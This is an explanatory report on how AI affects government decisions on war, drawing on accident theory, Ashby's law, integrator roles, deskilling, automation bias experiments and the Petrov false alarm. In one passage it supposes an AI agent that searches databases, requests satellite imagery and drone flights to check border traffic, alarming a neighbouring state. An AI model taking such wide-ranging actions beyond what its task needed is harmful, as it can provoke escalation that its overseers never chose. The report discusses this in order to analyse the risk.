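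In *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, Dejan Vuletić (2026), a researcher at Serbia's University of Defence, applies this theory to military AI. He argues that AI tightens coupling because it joins areas of work that used to be separate and shortens the time for decisions. In one of his examples, software classifies an ambiguous signal as hostile movement. The classification appears on shared screens, and officers at several levels begin to plan around it before anyone considers another explanation. He presents his findings as theoretical propositions, not tested results.

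Whether AI tightens the coupling in a decision on war depends on how a government uses it. In the example of the milk tankers, a leader with a week to decide would probably learn the truth, while one with ten minutes probably would not. Automated self-defence would remove even those ten minutes. But if software finds a warning three days earlier, people have more time to decide. Perrow's theory is also better at explaining accidents than at forecasting them. It gives no estimate of how often they will happen, and because complexity and coupling have no standard measure, it is easy to find both in any system that has already failed.

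The engineer Nancy Leveson shares Perrow's interest in interactions but is more hopeful about design. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a property of the whole system, which people must maintain by controlling how its parts work together. Reliable components are not enough to make the system safe. A ministry could test the warning, outlier and planning models separately, find that each met its specifications, and still send its leader the briefing about the tankers.

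Following Leveson, Assaad and Williams define safety as freedom from harm or other undesirable outcomes. They count an unnecessary resort to force as one such outcome, so a mistaken war is a safety failure as well as a political one. A NATO research group's study, described in GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), treats human control as part of a complex sociotechnical system, not as a single feature. A single feature such as an "approve" button would have been little use to the leader in the tanker example, because everything on the screen supported approval.

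### Ashby's law and the load on a staff

A different theory, the law of requisite variety, concerns the burden on the people who have to keep a system under control. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A Cybernetics Society collection of his aphorisms gives his short version as "only variety can destroy variety". This means that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances it faces. For example, a thermostat that can only switch the heating on cannot cool a room in summer, however well it measures the temperature.

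Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* expresses the law as a formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances that a regulator faces, V(R) is the variety of its responses and V(E) is the variety of the results. K is the variety that buffers absorb without an active response. Variety is logarithmic, so subtracting it in the formula means dividing the number of possibilities. If a staff faces 16 kinds of disturbance and has four responses, there will be at least 16 ÷ 4 = 4 different results, although it may want only one. A buffer reduces this number further. A force that can survive a first attack is one example of a buffer, because its government does not have to respond to every warning at once.

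A NATO white paper of March 2026 uses Ashby's law to argue that adding sensors and AI can multiply the variety that a staff must handle. Under the law's formula, if new sensors and models confront the staff with 64 kinds of alert but it still has only four responses, the minimum number of results rises from four to 16. If AI also helps the staff to prepare 16 suitable responses, the minimum falls back to four. Whether AI helps therefore depends on whether it adds more to the problems or to the responses.

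*Cognitive Superiority*, a paper on teams of people and autonomous machines, also applies Ashby's law but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that command systems with fixed, deterministic procedures lack the variety they need, and that adaptive machines are therefore part of the solution. Both arguments apply the law validly, but neither includes a measurement of the variety in an actual headquarters, so both remain analogies.

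Armies were managing variety long before they had computers. Niven and Capewell describe how drill made perhaps 100 soldiers behave as a single unit, so that one commander could control them, and how a headquarters increases the variety its commander can handle. They also see diminishing returns as a headquarters grows, because it spends more of its effort on running itself, information takes longer to pass through it, and the commander receives a more heavily processed version of events.

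One proposal is to give up some central direction and let many people act towards a common purpose. That may suit a complicated operation in the field, but it is hard to apply to a decision on whether to go to war, because even if a president shares the analysis with others, a state cannot have several offices each deciding independently whether to attack.

### Can AI reduce the load?

Many military writers recommend AI because staffs already have more information than they can use. *Centralised Command, Distributed Control, Disconnected Training?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, identifies cognitive overload as a critical risk and calls for a single interface that combines sensor data from several domains. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) propose using AI to condense reports going up the chain of command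 and distil guidance coming down. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on the experimental planning system COA-GPT, Gallitelli (2025) expects software that drafts courses of action to reduce the mental burden on commanders and staffs.

In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had about seven minutes to decide. They misidentified the airliner and reported that it was diving towards the ship when it was climbing. In a chapter of Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie's *Human, Machine, War* (2025), Andrew Gainer and two co-authors argue that correcting or automating the tasks that went wrong would be trivial with today's technology. They are probably right about the altitude, because comparing two radar readings takes no judgement and a computer can do it faster than a sailor under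 pressure.

But few questions in a decision on war are like that. The historian Lawrence Freedman, in a foreword to the same book, writes that AI is excellent at relatively narrow problems with plenty of information, such as plotting the path of an incoming missile. Many military problems are broader and come with less information. He adds that new technology seldom replaces the old, so the layers accumulate and interact, which makes command more difficult. Gainer and his co-authors believe AI can do more. They think current software could have warned Russia, before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, about its badly maintained systems and the scale of foreign support for Ukraine. This is much closer to a decision to use force, but they offer no test of the claim, and it is easier to know which data mattered after the invasion has failed.

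Ashby's law also implies that filtering works only when the differences it hides do not matter, and somebody has to know this in advance. Sorting 64 kinds of alert into 16 groups makes the staff's work easier, but if two alerts in the same group need different responses, the staff will handle at least one of them badly. Using the label "tanker" for both fuel and milk tankers is a filter of this kind. Similarly, a single interface saves people from checking several screens but makes them less likely to see one screen contradict another.

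Pfaff (2026) argues more plausibly in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that AI leaves commanders and staffs with less information to assemble and more to interpret. They therefore spend their time judging what the information means and how uncertain it is. An analyst may no longer have to copy figures between reports, but software complexity makes the remaining work of interpretation harder.

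### What missile-defence software already taught

Some of these worries are older than modern AI. Assaad and Williams compare them with earlier disputes about software in missile defence, whose history Rebecca Slayton traces from 1949 in *Arguments that Count* (2013). In 1985, for example, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He argued that nobody could ever trust the software, because it would be enormous, its designers could not know exactly what the attack would look like, and its first realistic test would be a nuclear war.

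Parnas was writing about programs that people wrote line by line, so untestable software, extreme time pressure and mistakes that spread are not unique to machine learning. Assaad and Williams still think that AI needs new approaches, because it is more capable and because people create, use and repurpose it so widely in civilian and military life. Dominika Kunertova takes a position between the two in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026), writing that military AI does not create new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

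This fits most of the evidence, with some qualification about training data. In 1985, a programmer's colleague could in principle find a mistake in the code by reading it. The mistake about tankers would be in thousands of labels that were correct for one customer and misleading for the next, so reading the code would not reveal it. Governments have always received misleading information, but they have less experience of buying software that has already learned from it.

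### How far the unpredictability is bounded

Assaad and Williams qualify their argument by saying that an AI system may be unpredictable, but only within its function (the purpose people gave it) and its capabilities (what it is able to do). A warning model may flag the wrong road or miss a convoy, but it will not draft an ultimatum. Someone who knows the range of possible outputs can prepare for all of them, including the wrong ones.

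This works well for systems with one task, and JAPCC describes current military AI as overwhelmingly of this type in its AI handbook for military leaders. But American defence staff now use general-purpose models, whose function changes with each request. A person may ask the same model to summarise a treaty in the morning and compare blockade options in the afternoon. The output is also barely bounded, because it can be almost any text.

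A machine's capabilities are still limited, but the limits are useful for planning only if people know them. A radar's specification includes its range, but nobody can write a complete list of what a large language model can do. Developers and customers discover many of its capabilities through testing and use.

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, weaken the bound further. Scale, an American AI company, promotes military agents that can "plan, test, and execute multi-step actions under human authority", and says that the United States has piloted such systems. If the vendor's description of its own product is accurate, an agent's behaviour depends heavily on the databases, communications and equipment it can reach.

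An agent asked to find out whether traffic near a border is unusual might search several databases, request new satellite images and ask for a drone to fly along the border. Each step could be within its permissions and make sense for the task, but the neighbouring state would see only a sudden increase in surveillance and might mistake it for preparation for an attack. The ministry could prevent this by allowing the agent to read data but not to request flights. The most dependable limit on an agent is therefore the access an organisation grants it, but that access can change whenever an administrator connects another tool.

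Restricting a system to a narrow range of outputs does not limit the consequences of those outputs. In the Petrov incident of 1983, the Soviet warning system performed only its intended function of reporting missile launches. Its report was one of the simplest a warning system can give, and it was wrong. The possible consequences depended on the people and procedures that received it.

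## How do roles, expertise and institutional learning change?

An organisation that adopts AI needs people to connect the system to its data, decide who receives the output and explain what the output means. Some of these jobs are new. Analysts, advisers and commanders keep their titles but do different work. Over time, the organisation may become better or worse at learning from its mistakes.

### Developers, integrators and users

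*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) sorts the people around an AI system into three groups. Developers build the system. Users, such as ministers, commanders and their advisers, act on its output. Integrators fit it into the organisation and stand between the developers and the users. They include project managers, lawyers, security specialists and interface experts. A few very experienced people belong to more than one group.

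Ideally, integrators start work before any software exists. While a ministry is deciding what it wants, they tell developers how the ministry works and tell users what is feasible. They help to find suitable data, make sure the model is rigorously tested, and work out how its output should fit with other intelligence. Then they teach users to interpret the results. After the launch, they handle maintenance and updates and plan for the system's eventual shutdown.

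The integrator's job exists because developers usually have little training in politics or military affairs, and most political and military users have little training in technology. In the milk tanker example, an integrator would have been best placed to notice that the company and the ministry meant different things by "tanker".

Integrators get little attention because nobody notices their work when it goes well. When it goes badly, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error", according to *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), an earlier version of the article. The summary of NATO's AI strategy discusses developing and using AI but mentions integration only in connection with interoperability. Integrators can also be hard to identify because they are employed in different ways and each military branch or intelligence service may have its own integrators.

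Müller and colleagues use an ordinary messaging app to illustrate what can go wrong without integrators. In 2025, senior American officials discussed a coming military operation in Yemen on Signal. One official's iPhone had stored a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion, so a journalist joined the group and could read the discussion as it happened, even though the encryption had not failed. Trained integrators would probably have seen the danger of using phones that update their contacts automatically to plan an attack, but only if the officials had asked them.

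### When integrators lack standing or knowledge

An integrator may have to tell a general or a minister that a tool they favour is unsafe. Some integrators will keep quiet, particularly those on temporary contracts, and a powerful user can overrule or dismiss those who speak up. Müller and colleagues compare this with the US Congress buying Abrams tanks when the Army would have preferred other equipment.

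Software is also hard to test on powerful users. A company can compare two versions of a screen across thousands of customers, but a ministry has only a handful of senior users, and an election may replace them before the next version is ready. They may also dislike features that make the tool safer. In an American military experiment with planning software, reported in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter their plans and avoided the tool's richer method. If integrators add too many checks to a language model, a minister may quietly go back to the public version.

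Lack of knowledge causes other failures. Few universities train integrators, so a ministry may hire a good engineer who knows little about law or intelligence. Even a well-trained integrator has an unclear goal. Users of a cipher know what they want from it, and they can tell that it has failed if the enemy acts on their messages. But if a government strikes first because a model predicts an attack, nobody can find out afterwards whether the attack would have come. There are also few past decisions on war to train or test a model on, and each new decision typically involves a new enemy.

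Müller and colleagues want governments to treat integration as a safety-critical job rather than junior technical work. Integrators' contracts and standing should reflect this, and integrators should have mandatory induction training, organised discussions with users and minimum standards for their responsibilities. The article groups questions for integrators under ten "pillars of responsible AI integration", starting with whether the ministry should use AI for the task at all. For an off-the-shelf language model, later questions lead to measures such as logging all inputs and outputs, requiring several independent human checks before an attack, and having one central way to switch the model off.

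The pillars come from a project on ethics in mathematics. People have used them in industry, research and teaching, but Müller and colleagues apply them to decisions on war only through a hypothetical case. Giving integrators more authority would also be risky. They have bargaining power because the system cannot work properly without them, and the article leaves open whether they should use that power to influence a decision on war. It may be hard to tell whether an integrator is delaying a system because it is unsafe or because they oppose the war.

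### What automation needs from an institution

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, gives reasons to expect that integration will remain an ongoing job after the software works. Lindsay divides decision-making into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI has made prediction much easier, but a prediction is useful only if it rests on good data and someone can judge what to do about it. A weather forecast, for example, gives the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet compared with carrying the umbrella.

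A simple version of this choice is to take the umbrella when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of rain, L is the harm of getting wet and C is the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. A model can estimate p, but L and C depend on what a person values. Similarly, two ministers could accept the same 30% chance of an invasion and still disagree about mobilising the army, because one is more afraid of the invasion and the other of provoking the neighbour.

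Businesses often have the data and judgement they need. A ride-hailing company, for example, has standard maps, records of previous trips and a clear purpose, and it operates under the rule of law. These conditions tend to be missing in war, because wars are rare, enemies conceal and falsify data, and people on the same side disagree about their aims. Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in the most bureaucratic parts of military life, such as logistics, personnel and some intelligence analysis. He also expects AI to make armed forces depend more on people, who have to repair the systems, negotiate access to data and keep deciding what to predict. Enemies will have reason to corrupt the data or to move a conflict into situations that the models' data do not cover and for which the government has no agreed policy.

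Part of this argument is out of date. Lindsay relies on a list of conditions for successful machine learning that excludes tasks needing common sense or long chains of reasoning, and current models can do many such tasks. But better reasoning does not make a cabinet agree on its aims. In a decision on war, AI should be more dependable for questions on which the government has good data. A government has good records of its own fuel, aircraft and troops, so a model could usefully estimate how long it would take to move a division. The government has much poorer data on what a foreign leader intends, and data cannot settle value judgements such as how many lives an island is worth.

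### Several agencies, several loops

Judgement is especially hard to settle when several organisations advise the same leader. Governments have promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear weapons, but Erskine and Miller ask whether there will be a single loop if rival agencies each bring the leader their own AI assessment. Even groups within one agency may develop separate systems. Erskine and Miller cite an article by the journalist Dexter Filkins in which a Washington insider said the National Security Agency "won't work with anybody". Lindsay also expects "loops within loops", with more friction between agencies as their systems come to depend on one another.

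Suppose three agencies use models to estimate the chance of an attack within a week, and get 80%, 60% and 25%. A coordinating office could send the leader the average, 55%, a figure none of them gave. The average would also hide why the agencies disagree. The agency with the highest estimate might count a raid on a border post as an attack, while the one with the lowest counts only a full invasion. If the office sends all three estimates instead, someone has to explain three opaque models to the leader in whatever time is left, and an adviser who already favours war can pick the 80%.

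Several loops can also protect a leader, because disagreement between them is a sign that at least one assessment is wrong. This works only if the agencies don't all use the same model or data feed. Erskine and Miller infer the problem from how agencies behave now, and give no case of a leader who has faced rival AI assessments.

### Deskilling or specialisation?

AI could take over work at every level of analysis. Müller and colleagues give three examples: spotting vehicles in an image, which junior staff do now; finding patterns in an enemy's movements, which takes a trained analyst; and setting out probable scenarios, which senior analysts do. Osoba sees deskilling as the downside of useful specialisation. This view makes the change less alarming, because an organisation does not need everyone to have every skill. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of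 Cognitive Offloading* describes a similar trade-off, in which AI reduces people's mental load but can also encourage them to hand over judgements they should make themselves.

Specialisation works well if the machine is reliable or if somebody else keeps the skill. It works less well if people become senior analysts by doing the junior tasks that the machine takes over. Someone who has spent two years looking at photographs of lorries has learned how often the obvious interpretation is wrong. A ministry that automates this work will have to teach that lesson in another way.

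Plans for dividing work between people and machines often assume that each has fixed strengths. A 2018 British defence ministry paper, for example, proposed designing tasks around what each does best. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, objects that such a division creates new weaknesses. If a machine does the routine work and a person only watches for errors, the person's attention tends to wander, as researchers have documented for decades. Bode prefers the term "distributed agency", meaning that the capacity to decide and act arises from the interaction between people and machines.

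Medicine offers more direct evidence of skill loss. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

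A hospital can detect a loss of skill among its doctors because they perform the same examination repeatedly and it can count what they find. A government may decide on a war once in ten years, so its advisers could lose a skill without anyone noticing until the next crisis. Even then, there would be too few decisions to calculate a rate and compare it with an earlier one.

### Renic on moral and political wisdom

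*AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) concerns an ability that is harder to measure than skill at finding adenomas. Neil Renic, who teaches military ethics at the University of New South Wales, examines the just war principle that a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. "Success" means something different in each war, which makes past wars poor training data for AI, and will, morale and luck are hard to quantify. Judging the prospect of success still looks like an ideal task for AI because it seems to call for a probability, and Renic accepts that people have often estimated that probability badly. Leaders tend to overrate their chances, and in 2022 both Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

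Renic worries more that AI will lead people away from the right questions. In Vietnam, American leaders relied on statistics such as the enemy body count and neglected the country's history and culture. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, a good enough model would have correctly predicted a swift military victory. But Libya then disintegrated politically, and slave markets eventually appeared on its coast. Renic thinks that leaders need a "tragic sensibility", an awareness that foresight is limited, uncertainty is permanent and ambition is dangerous. He expects reliance on AI to stifle it. Working with AI may also encourage action bias, the tendency to act when waiting would be better. Goalkeepers show this bias when they dive for a penalty instead of standing still.

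Leaders asked the wrong questions about Vietnam and Libya without using AI, and Renic does not test whether AI makes this problem worse. A cabinet could even use a language model to broaden the questions it considers, for instance by asking it for ten ways a quick victory might end badly. Erskine and Miller describe the more hopeful view of Karina Vold, another contributor to their project, who argues that AI could improve commanders' reasoning by helping them visualise a situation and offsetting fatigue.

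Osoba and Renic could both be right, because an organisation can become expert at using models while its leaders lose the habit of deciding without them. Osoba also wants technical know-how combined with cultivated judgement. Renic would protect that judgement by keeping some "slack", meaning time to weigh political, legal and moral questions even when software could produce an answer sooner. A missile attack might not allow any slack, but a government considering starting a war usually has more time.

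### "Borgs in the org"

Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University, extend the worry from individual leaders to the whole state. They borrow the phrase "Borgs in the org" from earlier work on organisations (the Borg are a part-human, part-machine species in science fiction). According to Erskine and Miller's summary, Erskine and Davis argue that embedded AI could reduce a state's capacity for institutional learning, and so make it less likely to respond to international criticism and obey norms against war.

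Erskine and Davis expect states to use many decision-support systems at many levels, rather than a single program that a president can consult or ignore. The output of one system would feed into the work of the next, so nobody could remove AI from the decision without rebuilding the procedure.

They also assume that a state can learn as an institution, meaning that it examines what it did and then changes its rules, procedures or culture in a way that outlasts the officials involved. Their example is the British inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war, which reported in 2016 that the government had not exhausted peaceful options and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then reviewed, among other things, how information and advice moved through the government.

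Erskine and Davis identify four ways in which embedded AI could obstruct this kind of learning:

- **Disrupted structures.** New flows of information bypass the old chains of command, and the reviews that went with those chains lapse, at least for a time.
- **Obscured decisions.** An inquiry can find a forecast in the files but may be unable to find out why the model produced it.
- **Institutional automation bias.** Accepting computer output without enough checking becomes part of the organisation's procedures and culture.
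- **Magnified conservatism.** Organisations already resist change, and models trained on the past make it harder to recognise new circumstances or consider options that no state has tried.

The result has been called "institutional atrophy". A state that cannot examine its own decisions cannot respond properly when others condemn them, so principles such as treating war as a last resort lose some of their influence. If this happened in many states, the norms that states share could also weaken.

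Researchers usually study automation bias in individuals or teams. In a large organisation it could build up as an analyst accepts a model's output, a superior accepts the analyst's report, and a minister accepts the superior's summary. But institutional automation bias can also exist when the people involved are sceptical. Suppose a ministry gives its analysts two hours to check each AI forecast. After a year of good forecasts it cuts this to 20 minutes, and later it abolishes the check and moves the staff elsewhere. A new analyst who distrusts a forecast then has no time, colleagues or procedure for testing it.

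Learning also requires accurate information about what happened. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, warns that militaries may view an operation's effects through the same data systems that informed the decision. If a system missed the civilians in a building before a strike, it may miss them afterwards too, in which case the military will record the strike as a success.

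Evidence supports parts of this argument. States hold inquiries and change their procedures, machine-learning models are often opaque, and experiments have found automation bias in individuals and teams. How these things combine inside a government is conjecture. Erskine and Davis cite no state with AI embedded as deeply as they expect, no measurement of automation bias in a whole ministry, and no inquiry that failed because of AI. They present the argument as preliminary, for others to test.

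With good logs, an inquiry could establish who saw a model's forecast, how long they spent on it, what warnings came with it and whether anyone asked about alternatives to war. It could do this without knowing why the model put the chance of attack at 85%. Knowing why would be more useful for correcting the model, although the ministry could also replace the model or stop using it for such forecasts.

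The link between learning and restraint is the least certain part of the argument. Erskine and Davis say that institutional learning is necessary for a state to adopt a norm as its own, but they do not claim that it is enough. After examining a war, a state may decide that it was right to fight and justify the next war more skilfully. A government that has learned nothing may still hold back from attacking because it fears sanctions or defeat, and its lack of learning might not show until those threats went away.

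## Do people and AI judge better together than apart?

An organisation that learns slowly may still decide well if its people and machines correct each other's mistakes, which is the hope behind the cognitive diversity that Osoba describes. A model can count 400 vehicles in a satellite image without its accuracy falling from fatigue, but it may count inflatable decoys as tanks. An analyst may lose count at 200 but still catch that mistake because they know the regiment left the area last month.

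An enemy can exploit the same difference. Decoys might mislead the model, and a forged letter from a defector might mislead the analyst. Fooling either one is enough to provoke an organisation that acts on a single warning, or to hide a real attack from an organisation that requires both to agree. The difference therefore helps only if the organisation handles disagreement well.

Karina Vold, whose view of AI is hopeful in Erskine and Miller's summary, also thinks it could help commanders narrow down their options. A staff short of time may develop only one plan, which the commander usually picks by intuition. Software could compare many plans against the terrain, the weather and the available forces, then suggest a few for closer study. It could also diagram how each plan might unfold. Wearable devices could warn commanders when they have slept too little to think clearly. Vold presents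 these as possible benefits to weigh against the risks, and does not recommend that governments adopt the tools.

AI's help with fatigue would be the easiest to test, because researchers can measure how sleep affects performance. Using AI to narrow the options is riskier, because a leader cannot choose a plan that the AI has left out. In 1962, software that ranked Kennedy's options by the number of missiles destroyed would have put the air strike first and the blockade last. People can also leave out a good option, but in a discussion somebody may ask why it is missing.

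Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who contributed a brief to Erskine's report, think that AI could also help leaders understand an adversary. In a crisis, leaders may mistake the other side's fear for aggression and overlook how threatening their own actions appear. AI might find patterns in the adversary's past and current behaviour that suggest fear. Wheeler and Holmes support this with thought experiments on the missile crisis and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed the Soviet Union. They also warn that relying on data could displace the personal contact through which leaders build trust.

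### The Petrov false alarm and the value of independence

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, though he later admitted that he had not been certain. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles.

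A calculation with invented numbers shows why a second opinion matters so much in this situation. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99% of attacks, and on nights without an attack it gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, which combines the original chance with the new evidence, the chance of an attack after an alarm is

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01

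or about 1%. This may seem too low for such an accurate system, but it is easier to see with whole numbers. In 10 million nights there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real.

Now suppose an analyst examines separate evidence and has the same error rates as the machine. The analyst would confirm about 98 of the 99 real alarms, but only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones. If the analyst confirms an alarm, the chance of an attack is 98 in 108, or about 91%. If the analyst rejects it, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

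An analyst who always defers to the machine would confirm all 10,100 alarms. That agreement would give the leader no extra evidence, so the chance of an attack would stay at about 1%. Even if the analyst accepts only one alarm in ten without checking and judges the rest independently, the analyst still confirms about 1,000 false alarms, and the chance of an attack when both agree is only 9%.

Independence here means that the analyst is no more likely to make a mistake when the machine has made one. A second AI model trained on the same data would probably not be independent, and neither would a person who could see only the machine's output. Petrov could doubt the satellite warning because he also had radar reports and a view of how a nuclear war would begin. An enemy who planted false evidence for both the person and the machine would make them err together.

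The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which the warning system cannot measure. If tension between the two countries made an attack 100 times as likely, raising the chance to 1 in 1,000, the chance of an attack after a single alarm would be about 50%. People who disagree about the political situation can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same alarm.

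A 1% chance of attack might justify a small, easily reversed precaution, such as moving aircraft, but would be a very poor reason to retaliate. Benjamin Zala, in another brief for Erskine's report, recommends limiting what governments use AI-assisted warning data for. He would prioritise research on tasks such as working out how to evade an attack and verifying arms control agreements.

### How well combinations have performed

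Most experiments on joint judgement concern civilian tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed, and the experiments produced 370 comparisons in total. Whether the combination did better depends on what it is compared with.

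Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The loss was slightly larger, 0.27, in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of answers. In creative tasks, such as writing a text, combinations had an advantage of 0.19, but there were too few of these comparisons to rule out chance.

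The results also depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the better one. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments in which people did different tasks with the same kind of AI help:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
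|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. Suppose an AI system answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person accepts 80% of its answers, chosen at random. In 64% of cases the person accepts a right answer (0.8 × 0.8), and in 4% the person reverses a wrong one (0.2 × 0.2). Together they are right only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone, even though the person's acceptance rate matches the AI's accuracy.

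This is why users need to calibrate their trust to the AI's reliability in individual cases as well as on average. Many designers try to help by showing how confident the AI is or explaining its answer, but neither made a significant difference across these experiments. Dividing the task in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it does better than people, may be more promising. But only three of the experiments tried this, and their average gain was too uncertain to count as evidence.

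Leaders can consult AI without obeying it. Governments have good legal and moral reasons not to let a machine decide on war, so the more relevant comparison is between people with AI and people without it. People with AI made better decisions, and their gain over people without it was larger, 0.74, when the AI alone did better than people alone. Advances in AI since 2023 could therefore improve human decisions while widening the gap between people with AI and AI alone.

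The experiments varied widely, so their average result is a poor guide to any particular task. They also required a correct answer or some other measure of quality. A ministry could score people and software on counting tanks or identifying missile launches, then give each task to whichever did better. It has no comparable score for deciding whether to go to war, so it cannot know whether its leader is more like the people who judged birds or those who judged hotel reviews.

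### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias has an opposite, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. Both have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missiles killed three people after an automated system misidentified aircraft. The operators' established practice was to rely on the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the *Vincennes* as an example of aversion, describing how the crew rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the Iranian airliner.

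The two studies used the same experiment. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as thoroughly tested or as still in testing. Neither study used a real AI system, and the researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

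In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn gave this task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. A short introductory course might therefore make an official more likely to trust AI too much.

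In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also no older than 25 and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds in which the AI had contradicted a participant's first answer:

| Mistake | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

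These are shares of all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. In a separate analysis of only the rounds in which it was wrong, adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, civilians had an 18.2% chance of following the advice and cadets had an 8.3% chance. On either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice from the AI.

The cadets were no better at accepting the AI's help. More than nine in ten of their mistakes in the table came from rejecting correct advice. Their resistance to bad advice did not help them recognise good advice, so training against automation bias may need to address aversion to AI advice separately.

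Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training in AI and military decisions may explain their advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds with no time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, who did little better than chance. The adjusted analysis took practice scores into account, but people who had barely learned the task may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they tried. The three years between the surveys also complicate the comparison, because ChatGPT and similar tools became popular in that time.

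There is some evidence that the cadets paid attention to reliability. They changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed the adviser was thoroughly tested, and whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. How the adviser was described made no significant difference to the civilians. When asked about AI, the cadets were more excited about it than the civilians but also more worried about its dangers, and less likely to believe it was more accurate than people.

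The high rate of aversion does not necessarily show distrust of the machine, since people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it. The advice was also wrong about as often as it was right. A ministry would presumably buy software that was right much more often, and rejecting nearly half of its correct advice would do more harm than ignoring the advice did here.

More reliable software can also make people less careful. An earlier review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is especially concerning in missile warning, where an officer may see years of correct output before the first serious mistake. The experiment did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which could mean missing a real attack.

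### What senior officers say they trust

Senior officers are closer than cadets to the people who advise a leader. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and political scientist, reports a survey experiment conducted in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint design, which changes several features of a scenario at random to find out which affect people's answers. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army was using a new AI technology against an equally powerful enemy. Nine features varied, including the technology's purpose, accuracy, autonomy and effect on casualties. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

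The officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most accurate technology and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 when people and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. The officers also trusted manually operated technology less than technology under shared control. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether an adversary such as China had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

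Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which fell to 0.47 when the technology put the most civilians at risk. This is strange if trust is, as Lushenko defines it, the expectation that a technology will perform reliably, because a weapon can work as expected and still kill a thousand civilians. The officers were probably also rating whether they approved of using the technology, so the survey is better evidence of what they would accept than of how well they would judge an AI system's advice.

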